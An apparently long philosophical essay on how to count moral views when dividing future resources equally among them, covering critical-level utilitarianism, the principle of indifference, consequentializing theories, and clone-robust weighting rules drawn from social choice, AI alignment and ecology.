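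Suppose people can use a galaxy in one of two ways. The spacious plan supports 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 each, and the crowded plan supports 1,000 billion with a welfare of 1 each. If c is the critical level, the spacious plan is worth 10(50 − c) billion and the crowded plan 1,000(1 − c) billion. The crowded plan is better only if c is below about 0.505. Someone with a critical level of 0.5 would choose the crowded plan, and someone with a level of 0.6 would choose the spacious one.

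Any two critical levels rank some outcomes differently. Adding a person whose welfare falls between them improves the world according to the lower level and makes it worse according to the higher one. By the ranking test, every value of c is therefore a separate view. There are infinitely many values between 0 and 1 alone, so an equal share of anything for each view would be zero.

The organisers might list only some of the levels. In the table, levels run from 0 to 10, and the family replaces total utilitarianism on the list, which also includes the religious tradition, the Kantians and the friends of wild nature.

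| Levels listed | Versions | The family's total share |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole family | 1 | 25% |
| Steps of 1 | 11 | 78.6% |
| Steps of 0.1 | 101 | 97.1% |
| Steps of 0.01 | 1,001 | 99.7% |

Nothing in the family's doctrine favours one step size over another. Counting only the levels that somebody actually holds would keep the number finite but wouldn't help much, because if the hundred utilitarians in the example each chose a slightly different level, they would get 100 of 103 shares, again about 97%.

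Grouping the levels by preferred use gives far fewer views. With only the spacious and crowded plans available, there are two, one for levels below 0.505 and one for levels above it. Suppose an engineer then invents a middle plan, which supports 100 billion people with a welfare of 8 each. The crowded plan is now best for levels below about 0.22, the middle plan for levels from there to about 3.33, and the spacious plan for anything higher. The family now counts as three views instead of two, so its share beside the three other views rises from 40% to 50%, even though nobody has changed their mind about ethics. With a continuous range of possible plans, the number of views could become infinite again.

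Near-sameness can't sort views into groups by itself, because it isn't transitive. Sameness is transitive, which means that if one view is the same as a second, and the second is the same as a third, the first is the same as the third. Suppose critical levels of 0 and 0.1 count as one view because they are nearly the same. Then 0.1 and 0.2 should count as one too, and so on. After a hundred such steps, total utilitarianism, whose critical level is 0, is the same view as one with a critical level of 10, whose adherents would choose the spacious plan and think the crowded one a catastrophe.

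Organisers could follow such chains only where real people hold the levels in between. Suppose that one group holds a level of 0 and another a level of 0.2, and that organisers join any levels within 0.1 of each other. The two groups count as separate views, and if there are three other views on the list, the two together get 40% of the resources. If a few people then adopt a compromise level of 0.1, the chain is complete and the whole family counts as one view. Its share falls to 25%, even though neither of the original groups has changed its level.

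Fixed boundaries avoid the chain but separate some views that are close together. If the boundaries are at whole numbers, levels of 0.9 and 1.1 count as two views, while 0 and 0.9 count as one. Moving the boundaries to 0.5, 1.5 and so on reverses both results. Organisers could also stop sorting views into groups and let shares depend on how similar the views are.

Weighting views by credence largely removes the difficulty. Greaves and Ord show that someone who maximises expected value and spreads her credence over several critical levels will act as if she had put it all in their credence-weighted average. For instance, 40% credence in total utilitarianism and 10% in a critical level of 5 have the same effect as 50% in a critical level of 1. She can therefore divide her list of views as finely as she likes without changing what she does.

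The members of a merged family could use the same method to decide how to use a single share. If half of them hold a level of 0 and half a level of 5, the average is 2.5, which favours the middle plan, the second choice of each half. But the organisers would need some other reason to merge the family.

### Equal chances have the same problem

Equal shares has the same structure as a rule that John Maynard Keynes called the principle of indifference, which probability theorists have argued over for more than a century. Under this principle, we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) retells one of Keynes's examples against it. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which, so each gets a probability of 1/3. But we could also say that he comes from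 France or the British Isles, and then France gets 1/2. Similarly, the Kantians get a larger share if we put two sects under one heading.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives a version for quantities that vary continuously, adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. How likely is it that the next cube's side will be at most half a foot? Such a cube is also one whose faces are at most a quarter of a square foot, and one whose volume is at most an eighth of a cubic foot. The answer is therefore 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over lengths, 1/4 if we spread it evenly over areas, and 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes.

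We can do the same with critical levels. Instead of stating c, adherents could say how many lives with a welfare of 1 it takes to match one life with a welfare of 50. A level of 0 corresponds to 50 lives, a level of 0.45 to about 90, and a level of 0.9 to 491. Suppose organisers give the family one share and divide it evenly among versions with levels from 0 to 0.9. If they space the versions evenly by critical level, those below 0.45 get half the share. If they space them evenly by number of lives, the same versions get about 9%. Both are reasonable ways to describe what adherents disagree about.

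One reply from defenders of the principle of indifference is that people should use it only where the possibilities are obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if a prize is behind one of three doors, hardly anyone would worry that redescribing the doors could give an answer other than 1/3. Keynes wanted to forbid the principle for possibilities that we can divide into more of the same kind. The statisticians Robert Kass and Larry Wasserman recommended using scientific judgement to choose a meaningful level of detail. Keynes's rule would prevent organisers from ever using equal shares for critical levels, because there are always more levels between any two. Using judgement might work, but the organisers' judgement would then determine the shares.

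Norton finds it far-fetched that one description would be specially suited to the principle. In his example, the competing descriptions are symmetrical. A glass holds water and wine, and the ratio of water to wine is somewhere between 1/2 and 2. Spreading the probability evenly over that ratio gives a 2/3 chance that there is more water than wine. But the ratio of wine to water is also between 1/2 and 2, and spreading the probability evenly over it gives a 2/3 chance that there is more wine, which contradicts the first result.

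The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle by requiring that equivalent descriptions of a problem lead to the same probabilities. This works for the question about the glass. Swapping the words "water" and "wine" leaves the problem unchanged, so the chance that there is more water must equal the chance that there is more wine, and each must be a half. But Norton argues that even simple problems can have several symmetries that imply incompatible answers. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel concludes that Jaynes's solution fails and that paradoxes of this kind still refute the principle in its general form. Moral views also have less symmetry, since swapping "Kantian" and "utilitarian" throughout an account of the two doctrines changes the account.

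The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, describes the principle of indifference as giving equal probability to possibilities that are similar in a certain respect. He says the hard part is explaining what should count as similar. Supporters of equal shares likewise need to explain in what respect one critical level, one form of Kantianism and a whole religious tradition are units of the same kind.

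Asking the public to decide wouldn't remove the dependence on the list. People often divide something differently when the same options are grouped differently, which psychologists call partition dependence. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, report that people lean towards spreading their choices and beliefs evenly over the options, much as investors spread savings over the funds in a plan. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, describe an earlier experiment by Fox and others, in which graduate students decided how a university should distribute financial aid among families with different incomes. Their answers depended on how the experimenters had divided incomes into brackets. Strong preferences can weaken the effect, so committed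 Kantians might resist it. But most people have no settled opinion about how much of the universe should go to prioritarians, and their answers would probably depend a good deal on how many kinds of prioritarian were listed.

Some critics of the principle of indifference would refuse to turn ignorance into exact probabilities. They would use a range, perhaps everything from 0 to 1, or decline to give a probability. Norton proposes a single degree of belief, "ignorance", which applies equally to France, to Ireland and to the British Isles as a whole. This removes the contradiction because degrees of this kind don't have to add up. The same approach can't be used to divide the future, because a galaxy that goes to one view is no longer available to another, so the shares must add up. The organisers could hand out nothing until they agreed on a count, but that would leave the galaxies untouched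 in the meantime and give the friends of wild nature a reason to delay agreement.

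## Counting views by their reasons, history or membership

Comparing views by the actions they require leaves out much of what their adherents care about. A believer who refuses to lie because God forbids it doesn't think she shares a morality with a neighbour who refuses because lies damage trust, even if neither ever lies. To explain the difference, she might point to her reasons, the history of her faith or her religious community, and organisers could count views by any of these.

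### Different reasons for the same acts

Suppose 50 of the 100 utilitarians are religious. They believe that acts are right because God wills them, and that God, being perfectly good, wills whatever produces the most welfare. The other 50 believe that acts are right because their outcomes are best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses nearly the same pair of doctrines as an example, citing William Paley for the religious one. Both groups would use a galaxy in the same way. But if organisers count views by their reasons, the utilitarians have two views out of five, and their share rises from 25% to 40%.

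Philosophers can produce such pairs by consequentialising a theory. Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. To consequentialise another theory is to keep its verdicts but redescribe whatever it forbids as a bad outcome. For example, one view is that lying is wrong because it breaks one of the Ten Commandments. Its consequentialist counterpart ranks outcomes in which the agent breaks a commandment below outcomes in which she breaks none. The counterpart forbids the same lies, but because their outcomes rank lower.

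James Dreier described this recipe in 1993, and Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that it works for any plausible theory. It also works in other directions. The book chapter *going algorithmic* describes a rival group, the "deontologizers", who promise to find a non-consequentialist counterpart for every consequentialist theory. Utilitarianism, for example, becomes a form of Kantianism if we say that right acts are those that show proper respect for humanity, and that an act shows such respect if and only if it maximises pleasure.

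Under a reasons test, the utilitarians could use the recipe to count as several views. One group could appeal to outcomes, another to God's will, a third to respect for humanity and a fourth to the virtues. All four would add that the right act is always the one that maximises welfare. They would then hold four of the seven views and get 57% of the future, which they would all use in the same way. Organisers would struggle to detect this, because people's reasons are much harder to observe than what they do with their share.

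There are limits to the recipe. Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, takes consequentialism to require a single ranking of possible worlds, the same for everyone, with an act being right exactly when it brings about the best world available. He proves that a theory fits this pattern if and only if it meets three conditions:

- The same options are right whoever is choosing.
- At least one option is always right.
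- If one option is right and another wrong in some situation, the second is never right when the first is available.

Many people's views break the first condition, because they think that I mustn't violate one person's rights even to stop somebody else from violating two people's. Consequentialisers often respond by giving each agent her own ranking, but Brown replies that this leaves no single good that everybody ought to maximise. A view with several absolute prohibitions can break the second condition, because someone may be unable to obey all of them.

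To show how a view can break the third, Brown invents a theory on which an option is right if it produces at least 80% as much wellbeing as every alternative. When the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the first two are right and the one worth 80 is wrong, so 100 would have to rank above 80. When the options are worth 100, 80 and 60, both 100 and 80 are right, so they would have to rank equally.

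Brown's result does little to stop the utilitarians from being counted as several views. It identifies theories whose verdicts no consequentialist theory could match, but organisers who compare verdicts would count those theories separately anyway. The utilitarians, by contrast, want to present one set of verdicts under several explanations.

Organisers wouldn't get a safer list of views by using textbook headings. In *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism*, Portmore criticises the usual division into deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics for treating the three as mutually exclusive. Consequentialism is also too broad to be a single moral view because, as Brown notes, it becomes a particular theory only when someone adds an account of what is good.

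### What matters and how it matters

A reasons test needs a precise way to state a view's reasons. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory in two parts, one specifying which properties of the options matter in each situation and the other specifying which sets of properties outweigh which. An option is permissible if its relevant properties at least match those of every alternative when weighed this way.

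Dietrich and List's method covers some views that no ranking of options can express. In an example from Amartya Sen, a polite guest may take any slice of cake except the biggest. She may take the medium slice when a larger one is on the plate, but not when the only other slice is smaller. No ranking of the slices fits both verdicts. The method can represent her rule because it allows properties that depend on what else is available, such as being polite.

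We can use their method to compare the two groups of utilitarians. Suppose people must choose between plan A, with a total welfare of 15, and plan B, with a total of 10.

| | Secular utilitarians | Religious utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| What matters about plan A | Its total welfare is 15 | God wills it |
| What matters about plan B | Its total welfare is 10 | Nothing, since God doesn't will it |
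| How it matters | More welfare outweighs less | Being willed by God outweighs not being willed |
| Permissible plan | A | A |

If a plan with a welfare of 5 replaces plan A, both groups switch to plan B. The relevant fact about plan B is the same as before for the secular group, but it has changed for the religious group because God now wills the plan. Dietrich and List would therefore classify the secular theory as consequentialist and the religious one as non-consequentialist, even though the two always permit the same plans.

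A reasons test can also merge views that disagree about what to do. The tradition's three sects want to build different temples, but they all think that what matters is whether an act accords with God's will. They disagree only about which acts God wills, so by this test they hold one view. If each sect instead says that what matters is obedience to its own prophet, they hold three views.

The organisers would therefore have to decide how to describe and count properties before they could count views. Dietrich and List show that a theory with several relevant properties can be redescribed as having only one if we can combine properties however we like. For example, someone who values happiness and knowledge separately could be said to value a single compound of the two. They suggest allowing only properties that are natural, simple or salient to humans. This rules out contrived cases but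 doesn't settle whether "God's will" is one property or three.

### When rival theories agree

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival theories give the same verdicts. Kantians, on his account, ask which principles everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. Parfit argued that everyone has enough reason to choose the principles that would make things go best, and that no other principles pass this test. Rule-consequentialists also recommend the principles that would make things go best. The contractualist T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and Parfit thought the answer was the same. The argument requires people to have enough reason to accept principles under which they may lose a great deal, which a Kantian could deny.

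Parfit compared the three groups to people climbing one mountain from different sides. Dietrich and List point out that accepting that theories may converge in this way doesn't commit us to accepting that these three do.

Suppose contractualists and rule-consequentialists join the original list, making six views. They and the Kantians together get half of the future. If organisers compare verdicts and find Parfit's argument convincing, these three views count as one out of four, and their joint share falls to 25%. They keep their half if organisers compare reasons instead. A Kantian who expects a comparison of verdicts therefore has a strong incentive to find a mistake in Parfit's argument.

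Whether two views that differ only in their reasons should get separate shares depends partly on how much reasons matter. Dreier considers theories that agree in every verdict to be the same theory in different notation, much as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Dietrich and List compare the dispute to one about science, where some philosophers think a theory only has to fit the observations and others think that at most one of the competing explanations is true. They side with the second group. But even if only one of two groups of utilitarians is right about why welfare matters, they don't need separate galaxies, because each would be content with the result if the other controlled their whole joint share.

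A better argument for separate shares is that people's reasons affect how they would change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of believers in God's will who become convinced that God isn't good and wants people to torture children for fun. They would have to conclude that such torture is right, whereas a consequentialist's view of right and wrong doesn't depend on what God wants. Two groups that agree today could disagree sharply after a change in theology, and the future is long enough for many such changes.

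The organisers could deal with this by giving the two groups a single joint share and agreeing in advance to divide it if their plans ever diverge, which would leave each kind of utilitarian with 12.5%. Neither group would then have to keep sharing with people it had come to oppose, and no one would gain by inventing new reasons.

### Families of views

A historical test treats a view as a lineage. Christians trace their teaching to the same founder, whatever they now disagree about, and most utilitarians can trace theirs to Jeremy Bentham. If each lineage counts once, a schism doesn't add a view, so the tradition's three sects have 25% between them however often they divide. A view can also change and keep its share, as the Mormon Church would have done after giving up polygamy.

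The number of families depends on how far back the organisers look. If they start with Abraham, they can count Judaism, Christianity and Islam as one family. If they start in the year 700, they will find at least three families, and if they start in 1600, they will also find separate Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant branches of Christianity. Because each family gets an equal share, a later starting date gives these religions a larger combined share.

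Counting by history also requires a rule for dividing a tradition's share among its branches. Suppose a tradition has 25% of the future, sect A leaves first, and the rest later split into B and C. If every split divides a share in half, A gets 12.5% and B and C get 6.25% each. If B had left first, B would get the 12.5%, even if the sects had the same beliefs and the same 200 members in both histories. Each sect would therefore have a reason to claim that it left first, and such claims could be hard to disprove when the records are old and the sects wrote them.

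Lineages can also merge. The religious utilitarians draw on both the tradition and Bentham, so organisers would have to choose one ancestor for them or let them inherit from both. Two peoples who had never met could also arrive at the same doctrine, and they would count as two families even if their members wanted exactly the same things.

A strict historical test would hardly ever count a new view as a new family, because nearly every moral thinker borrows from earlier ones. Under a looser test, a sect's leaders could gain their own share by claiming that their founder had received an entirely separate revelation.

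### How many denominations?

Published counts of Christian denominations run to tens of thousands, largely because compilers commonly count a church once for every country in which it is organised. Under this rule, the Catholic Church contributes a denomination for nearly every country in the world, although it has one pope and one catechism. A church that operates in only one country counts once, even if its members disagree bitterly about doctrine. The total is useful for studying how churches are organised, but it isn't a count of different beliefs.

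The invented tradition's share depends heavily on which unit is counted. Suppose its three sects have seven governing bodies, some of which work in more than one country, and 27 congregations. The last column gives the tradition's total share if each unit counted in that row is a separate view, alongside the Kantians, the utilitarians and the friends of wild nature.

| What organisers count | Number | Tradition's share |
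|---|---|---|
| Founders | 1 | 25% |
| Sects | 3 | 50% |
| Governing bodies | 7 | 70% |
| Governing bodies, once per country | 12 | 80% |
| Congregations | 27 | 90% |

With 30,000 denominations on the list, the other three views would together get about 0.01% of the future. Counting organisations also favours views whose followers form them. Kantians have no governing bodies like those of churches, so a rule written for churches would count them as one view at most, however much they disagree among themselves.

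### Asking people what they belong to

Organisers could avoid judging doctrine by asking people which moral or religious group they belong to and counting the different answers. The congregations' own answer would then settle their dispute with the tradition's leaders over whether they are a separate faith. Supporters of equal respect might also welcome letting people describe themselves.

But people can easily change their answers. If groups had to meet a minimum size, they would again race to split, and shares would end up roughly proportional to headcount. Even that would fail if people could join several groups. With a minimum of 100 members, the 100 utilitarians could found ten societies, all with the same members, and receive ten of 13 shares, or 77% of the future. Limiting each person to one group prevents this but forces people with divided loyalties to pick a side.

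Many people have divided loyalties. Suppose 100 believers leave the tradition and start caring equally about total welfare and wild nature. The organisers could record this mixture as a fifth view. Each view would then get 20%, and since the new group would give half of its share to each cause, welfare and wild nature would end up with 30% each. Or the organisers could record each person in the group as half a utilitarian and half a friend of wild nature. The list would then stay at four views, and each cause would keep its 25%. The facts about the 100 people don't determine which record is correct, and if mixtures count as views, there is as much reason to list a 60–40 mixture as an even one.

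Under a membership test, a view that nobody holds gets nothing. That seems reasonable if equal shares are meant to respect people, because an extinct religion has no believers left to respect. It seems less reasonable if they are meant to give every view that might be correct a chance, since the correct view may be one that people abandoned long ago or haven't thought of yet. But there are endless possible views, so organisers couldn't give each of them an equal share. The line between held and unheld views is also easy to cross, because without a minimum size, one convert to a dead religion could claim a full share for it.

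People who share a name for their view can also disagree seriously. Suppose half of the friends of wild nature want to leave lifeless planets untouched, while the other half want to seed them with plants and animals. All 100 belong to the same society and say so when asked, so they count as one view, but they will want incompatible things done with the galaxies they receive. Conversely, two societies with different names and a long rivalry can have identical plans.

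### Doing without theories

The trouble may lie in assuming that morality comes in separate theories. The philosopher Jennifer Carr argued in 2020 that a person who is unsure what is right can decide what to do without listing theories. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, which develops her approach, describes it as spreading credence over statements about how good or bad a particular act really is, whichever moral theory is correct.

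Suppose a woman is thinking of breaking a promise. She has 50% credence that this would be acceptable, 40% that it would be wrong but not evil, and 10% that it would be monstrous. If she gives these possibilities values of 0, −10 and −100, the expected value of breaking the promise is

0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −14.

If she is sure that keeping it has a value of −5, because it will cause her some trouble, she should keep it. She doesn't need to know whether her doubts come from Kantianism or utilitarianism, or how many versions of each there are.

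*The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* also distinguishes between being unsure of a value and thinking that there is no exact value. Chile, for example, has no single latitude to be unsure about, so the best way to give its latitude is as a range, from 17 to 56 degrees south. Some moral views may also be imprecise. A Kantian who can't say exactly how terrible a disaster must be to justify a lie might hold one imprecise view, in which case it would be a mistake to divide her among a hundred precise ones. Counting each imprecise view once would shorten the list considerably, though organisers would still have to decide what to do with imprecise views that partly overlap.

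*Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, a reply to Carr, objects that avoiding theories doesn't remove the need to justify comparisons of value. The woman with the promise still has to explain why "monstrous" is ten times as bad as "wrong but not evil". The reply then argues that people can use Carr's method anyway.

Supporters of equal shares can't simply adopt Carr's approach, because it produces one decision for one person, and they want to give separate resources to people with different convictions. Without a list of views, there would be no recipients. But Carr's approach suggests that the need for a count comes from the equal-share rule, since people can reason carefully about right and wrong without knowing how many moral theories there are.

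### Counting for a purpose

The tests give different counts even for the same thousand people. Suppose the three sects share a founder and all say that God's will is what matters, but they want different temples and call themselves separate faiths. Suppose also that the Kantians agree among themselves, and that the utilitarians and the friends of wild nature are divided as described above.

| What must match for views to count as one | Tradition | Kantian | Utilitarian | Wild nature | Total views | Tradition's share |
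|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 43% |
| Reasons | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 17% |
| Historical origin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Group membership | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 50% |

Counting by reasons and counting by membership give the same number of views, but the tradition's share is three times as large under one as under the other. None of the four tests misdescribes anybody. One conclusion is that there is no correct number of views because they can be counted in different ways, so a rule that gives each view an equal share does not determine how large the shares are.

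Supporters can reply that many useful counts depend on a purpose. Philosophers who consequentialise theories already work this way. Some are looking for the true explanation of right and wrong, so they treat a theory and its consequentialist counterpart as rivals. Dreier wants to show that the distinction between them is empty, so he treats them as one. Seth Lazar translates his own non-consequentialist theory into consequentialist terms so that he can apply decision theory when information is incomplete. S. A. Schroeder holds in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that whether we should consequentialise a theory matters more than whether we can, and the answer depends on what we hope to achieve.

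The reply is good but limited. If equal shares are meant to keep people from having to share galaxies with others who would use them differently, organisers should compare plans for using galaxies. The religious and secular utilitarians then count as one view, and the two kinds of nature lover count as two. A Kantian who dislikes the result can still see why the organisers counted that way and check whether they applied the same test to everyone.

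Supporters of equal shares have more than one purpose, however. Those who want to respect people's convictions have some reason to count the religious utilitarians as a separate view, since they understand their morality as obedience to God. Those who want to protect small views from being outvoted inside a larger group have a reason to separate the nature lovers, even though they belong to one society. If organisers may choose a purpose after seeing the shares, they can justify almost any result in the table. They would need to agree on the purpose first, preferably before anyone knows which groups it will favour.

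Even an agreed purpose may not determine how much two views must differ to count separately. Two sects might agree on how to use 99% of a galaxy and disagree only about where to put one temple, while two others agree about nothing. If organisers count any difference in plans, each pair gets two full shares, although the first pair could accept a single share almost as easily as the utilitarians could.

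## Shares that shrink as views become more alike

Organisers could let two sects' joint share grow gradually with the difference between their views, from one portion when they want exactly the same thing to two when they have little in common. Organisers would then not have to decide whether sects that disagree only about one temple hold one view or two.

De Frutos's theorem doesn't rule this out, because a gradual rule uses the distance between each pair of views as well as their names and sizes. The distance is zero for exact clones and grows as the views differ more.

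Computer scientists have designed such rules for other purposes. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) considers a news feed that picks posts at random. If every post has the same chance of appearing, someone who uses AI to write a thousand versions of one claim can fill the feed with it. The versions differ in wording and tone, so a search for exact duplicates misses them, and no cut-off for similarity reliably separates copies from independent posts. The paper proposes keeping every post but giving similar posts smaller chances of appearing. We can apply the same mathematics to moral views, with shares of the future in place of chances of appearing. As under the equal-share rule, a view's share doesn't depend on how many people hold it.

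### Four conditions

Berriaud and colleagues want a rule to meet conditions that come down to four ideas:

- Positivity: every view gets some share.
- Symmetry: if two views could trade places without changing the pattern of distances, they get equal shares.
- Continuity: small changes in the views change the shares only slightly, and views that are close together get similar shares.
- Locality: adding near-copies of a view has almost no effect on views that are further from it than some chosen limit.

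Positivity means that nobody can reduce a view's share to zero by adding copies of it. Continuity prevents the sudden jumps that led Tideman to reject merging duplicates before an election. Locality ensures that a schism in the religious tradition doesn't reduce the Kantians' share.

*Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) shows that the other conditions conflict with requiring that a view and its near-copies together always get what the view would have got alone. Suppose the only views are Kantianism and three sects, A, B and C, which are all very close together. Under this requirement, the sects get half of the future between them. If B and C are much closer to each other than to A, they count as copies of a single view, so A gets 25% and the other two get 12.5% each. But if all three sects are equally far apart, symmetry gives each of them 16.7%, so tiny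 changes in the distances between the sects can move A's share from 25% to 16.7%.

As the differences among the sects shrink towards nothing, the two arrangements become almost impossible to tell apart, yet A still gets 25% in one and 16.7% in the other. In the first arrangement, A also gets twice as much as B, although their views are now nearly the same. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore give up the stronger requirement and ask only that distant views keep their shares.

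### Averaging over radii

Berriaud and colleagues build a rule that meets the four conditions. For a given radius r, the rule links every pair of views that are at most r apart. Two views belong to the same class if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other views. Every class gets the same total share, which its members divide equally. The rule calculates these shares for every radius from zero up to the limit and averages the results.

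Suppose views A and B are 0.2 apart, C is at a distance of 1 from both, and the radii are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5. At radii below 0.2 there are no links, so each view is its own class and gets a third. From 0.2 upwards, A and B form one class, so they get a quarter each and C gets half. The smaller radii make up 40% of the range and the larger ones 60%, so the final shares are

A and B: 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/4 ≈ 28.3% each,
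C: 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/2 ≈ 43.3%.

More generally, if A and B are a distance d apart, their joint share is 1/2 + d/3 for d up to the limit of 0.5. It rises steadily from 50% for exact clones to 66.7% for views that count as fully separate. At a distance of 0.01, which might be about right for the sects that disagree about one temple, the joint share is 50.3%.

In the example with a thousand people, suppose the tradition's three sects are 0.2 apart from one another and every other pair of views is 1 apart. With the same limit, the tradition gets 35%, and the Kantians, the utilitarians and the friends of wild nature get 21.7% each. The tradition would get 25% if its sects counted as one view and 50% if they counted as three.

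Sects can still gain by splitting, but the gain is limited. If A's adherents keep adding versions of their view, each 0.2 from all the others, their total approaches 70% and C keeps at least 30%. If the versions are only 0.02 apart, their total never exceeds 52%. Under the equal-share rule, their total would approach 100% in both cases.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a general bound. Suppose there are n views to begin with, and an attacker adds any number of copies within a distance ρ of one of them. If the radii are spread evenly up to a limit α, the copies and the original together get at most

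(the earlier joint share of the original and all views within α of it) + 2n²ρ/α.

The number of copies doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more of them eventually stops increasing the attacker's share. But the n² makes the guarantee weak for long lists. With 100 views, the bound exceeds 100%, and so rules nothing out, unless the copies lie within a 20,000th of the limit. The rule did much better than this when Berriaud and colleagues simulated feeds of 30 posts. As they added copies, the attacker's share levelled off at an amount roughly proportional to ρ/α.

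### The same three views under other rules

Developers often train AI by asking people which of two answers they prefer and fitting a scoring model to their choices. Near-identical answers in the data can distort the scores, a problem that Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) set out to fix in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. In one test, they used a language model to write descriptions of Paris and to simulate the people judging them. Under the standard method, adding near-copies changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art.

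Their remedy treats all possible answers as points on a map. Each answer in the data gets a weight equal to the fraction of the map that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Mathematicians call these regions Voronoi cells. With these weights, the scores for Paris stayed roughly the same when near-copies were added.

Voronoi weights for A, B and C require a map of all possible views. If the map is a square with sides of 1, with A and B on the left edge and C almost on the right edge, A and B get 25.9% each and C gets 48.2%. If we extend the map one unit to the right, C's share rises to 74.1%, even though no view has moved. Organisers would have to decide how much room to leave for views that nobody holds.

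Voronoi weights can also treat near-copies very unequally. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, an answer in the corner of a square map has a weight of 37.5%. When a near-copy is added beside it, the original's weight falls to 2.5% and the copy gets 39.5%. This hardly matters in training, because the two answers will get almost the same score and only their joint weight counts. But a breakaway sect positioned like the copy would take nearly all of its parent church's share, and the church might respond by moving its doctrine just past the sect's.

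Berriaud and Wattenhofer list this among the faults of Voronoi weights. They also point out that the weights can jump when near-copies become exact copies, and that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of map.

Ecologists have a different way to discount duplicates. A pond with six species of barnacle seems less diverse than one with six very different animals, but many standard measures give the two the same score. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold propose measures that also use the similarity between species, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is an effective number of species, meaning the number of equally common, completely different species that would be just as diverse.

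One version, called order 2, divides 1 by the average similarity of two individuals drawn at random. Suppose A, B and C are equally common, A and B have a similarity of 0.8, and C has nothing in common with either. Of the nine equally likely ordered pairs, three pair a view with itself (similarity 1), two pair A with B (0.8), and four pair C with A or B (0). The average is 4.6/9, so the effective number of views is 9/4.6, or about 1.96. It is slightly below two because A and B make up two thirds of the list.

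Effective numbers that account for similarity don't depend much on where a biologist draws the line between species. Leinster and Cobbold describe a community in which three completely different species make up 10%, 30% and 60% of the population. Biologists then reclassify the largest as two species of 30% each. If we treat the two new species as completely different, the version of the measure based only on dominance doubles from 1.67 to 3.33. If we give them a similarity of 0.9, it rises only to about 1.75.

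Leinster and Meckes (2015), in *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, show how to find the proportions of each species that would make a community as diverse as possible. This gives organisers a way to divide shares, which an effective number alone doesn't. In a pond with two similar frog species and one newt species, each frog species would get 26.1% and the newt 47.8%. The same calculation gives A and B 26.3% each and C 47.4%. They also prove that at least one set of proportions is best however much weight we give rare species relative to common ones, so organisers wouldn't have to choose a weighting.

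Maximising diversity may leave some views with nothing. Suppose two opposed views have nothing in common, and a third group holds a compromise with a similarity of at least 0.5 to each. Diversity is greatest when the opposed views get half each and the compromise gets zero. Leinster and Meckes defend such results with the example of a forest that contains one species of oak and eleven of pine, all equally common. Removing one pine species makes the forest less dominated by pine, so it is reasonable to say that diversity has increased. This reasoning may suit forests, but people who hold a compromise view care about the future as much as anyone else, and positivity would guarantee them a share.

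Leinster and Meckes show that no species is eliminated when the similarities come from a family tree. For instance, two species might have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a genus, 0.5 if they share only a family, and 0 otherwise. *Decomposition of the Leinster-Cobbold Diversity Index* (2022) uses only similarities of this kind because they make the mathematics much simpler.

Organisers could also use a family tree directly and divide the resources equally at every fork. If A and B share a branch, they get 25% each and C gets 50%. This keeps A and B's joint share fixed, but it ignores how far apart they are. Shares can also change abruptly when the tree does. Suppose A is at 0 on a line, B at 0.49 and C at 1. B is closer to A, so they share a branch and A gets 25%. If B moves to 0.51, it joins C's branch and A's share doubles to 50%, although A hasn't changed. Under radius averaging with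 a limit of 0.5, A's share would rise by only half a percentage point.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer make a similar complaint about sorting points into clusters and giving each cluster the same weight. They think a tree of clusters could soften the jumps by letting points share weight at several scales.

| Rule | A | B | C | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | Splitting pays without limit |
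| Radius averaging | 28.3% | 28.3% | 43.3% | Someone must set the limit |
| Voronoi weights, square map | 25.9% | 25.9% | 48.2% | Near-copies can get very different shares |
| Maximum diversity | 26.3% | 26.3% | 47.4% | Some views can get nothing |
| Equal division at each fork | 25% | 25% | 50% | Small changes can redraw the tree |

### A long row of small differences

Critical-level views are harder to handle than the near-copies A and B because they can form a long row in which each view is close to its neighbours but the two ends are far apart. Suppose again that the list contains levels from 0 to 10 and three unrelated views, and let the distance between two levels be the difference between them.

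Radius averaging with a limit of 0.5 doesn't help here. With levels in steps of 0.1, for example, a radius of 0.2 links the level of 3 to every level from 2.8 to 3.2, and links its neighbour at 3.1 to every level from 2.9 to 3.3. Because their links differ, the two levels belong to different classes. The same is true of every pair of levels at every radius up to the limit, so the family gets exactly what it would under equal shares. This doesn't contradict the bound on copies, which isn't informative for a family spread over 20 times the limit.

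Strict classes avoid the chains that could join a whole family of views into one, but they also count every near-copy in a long row as a full view.

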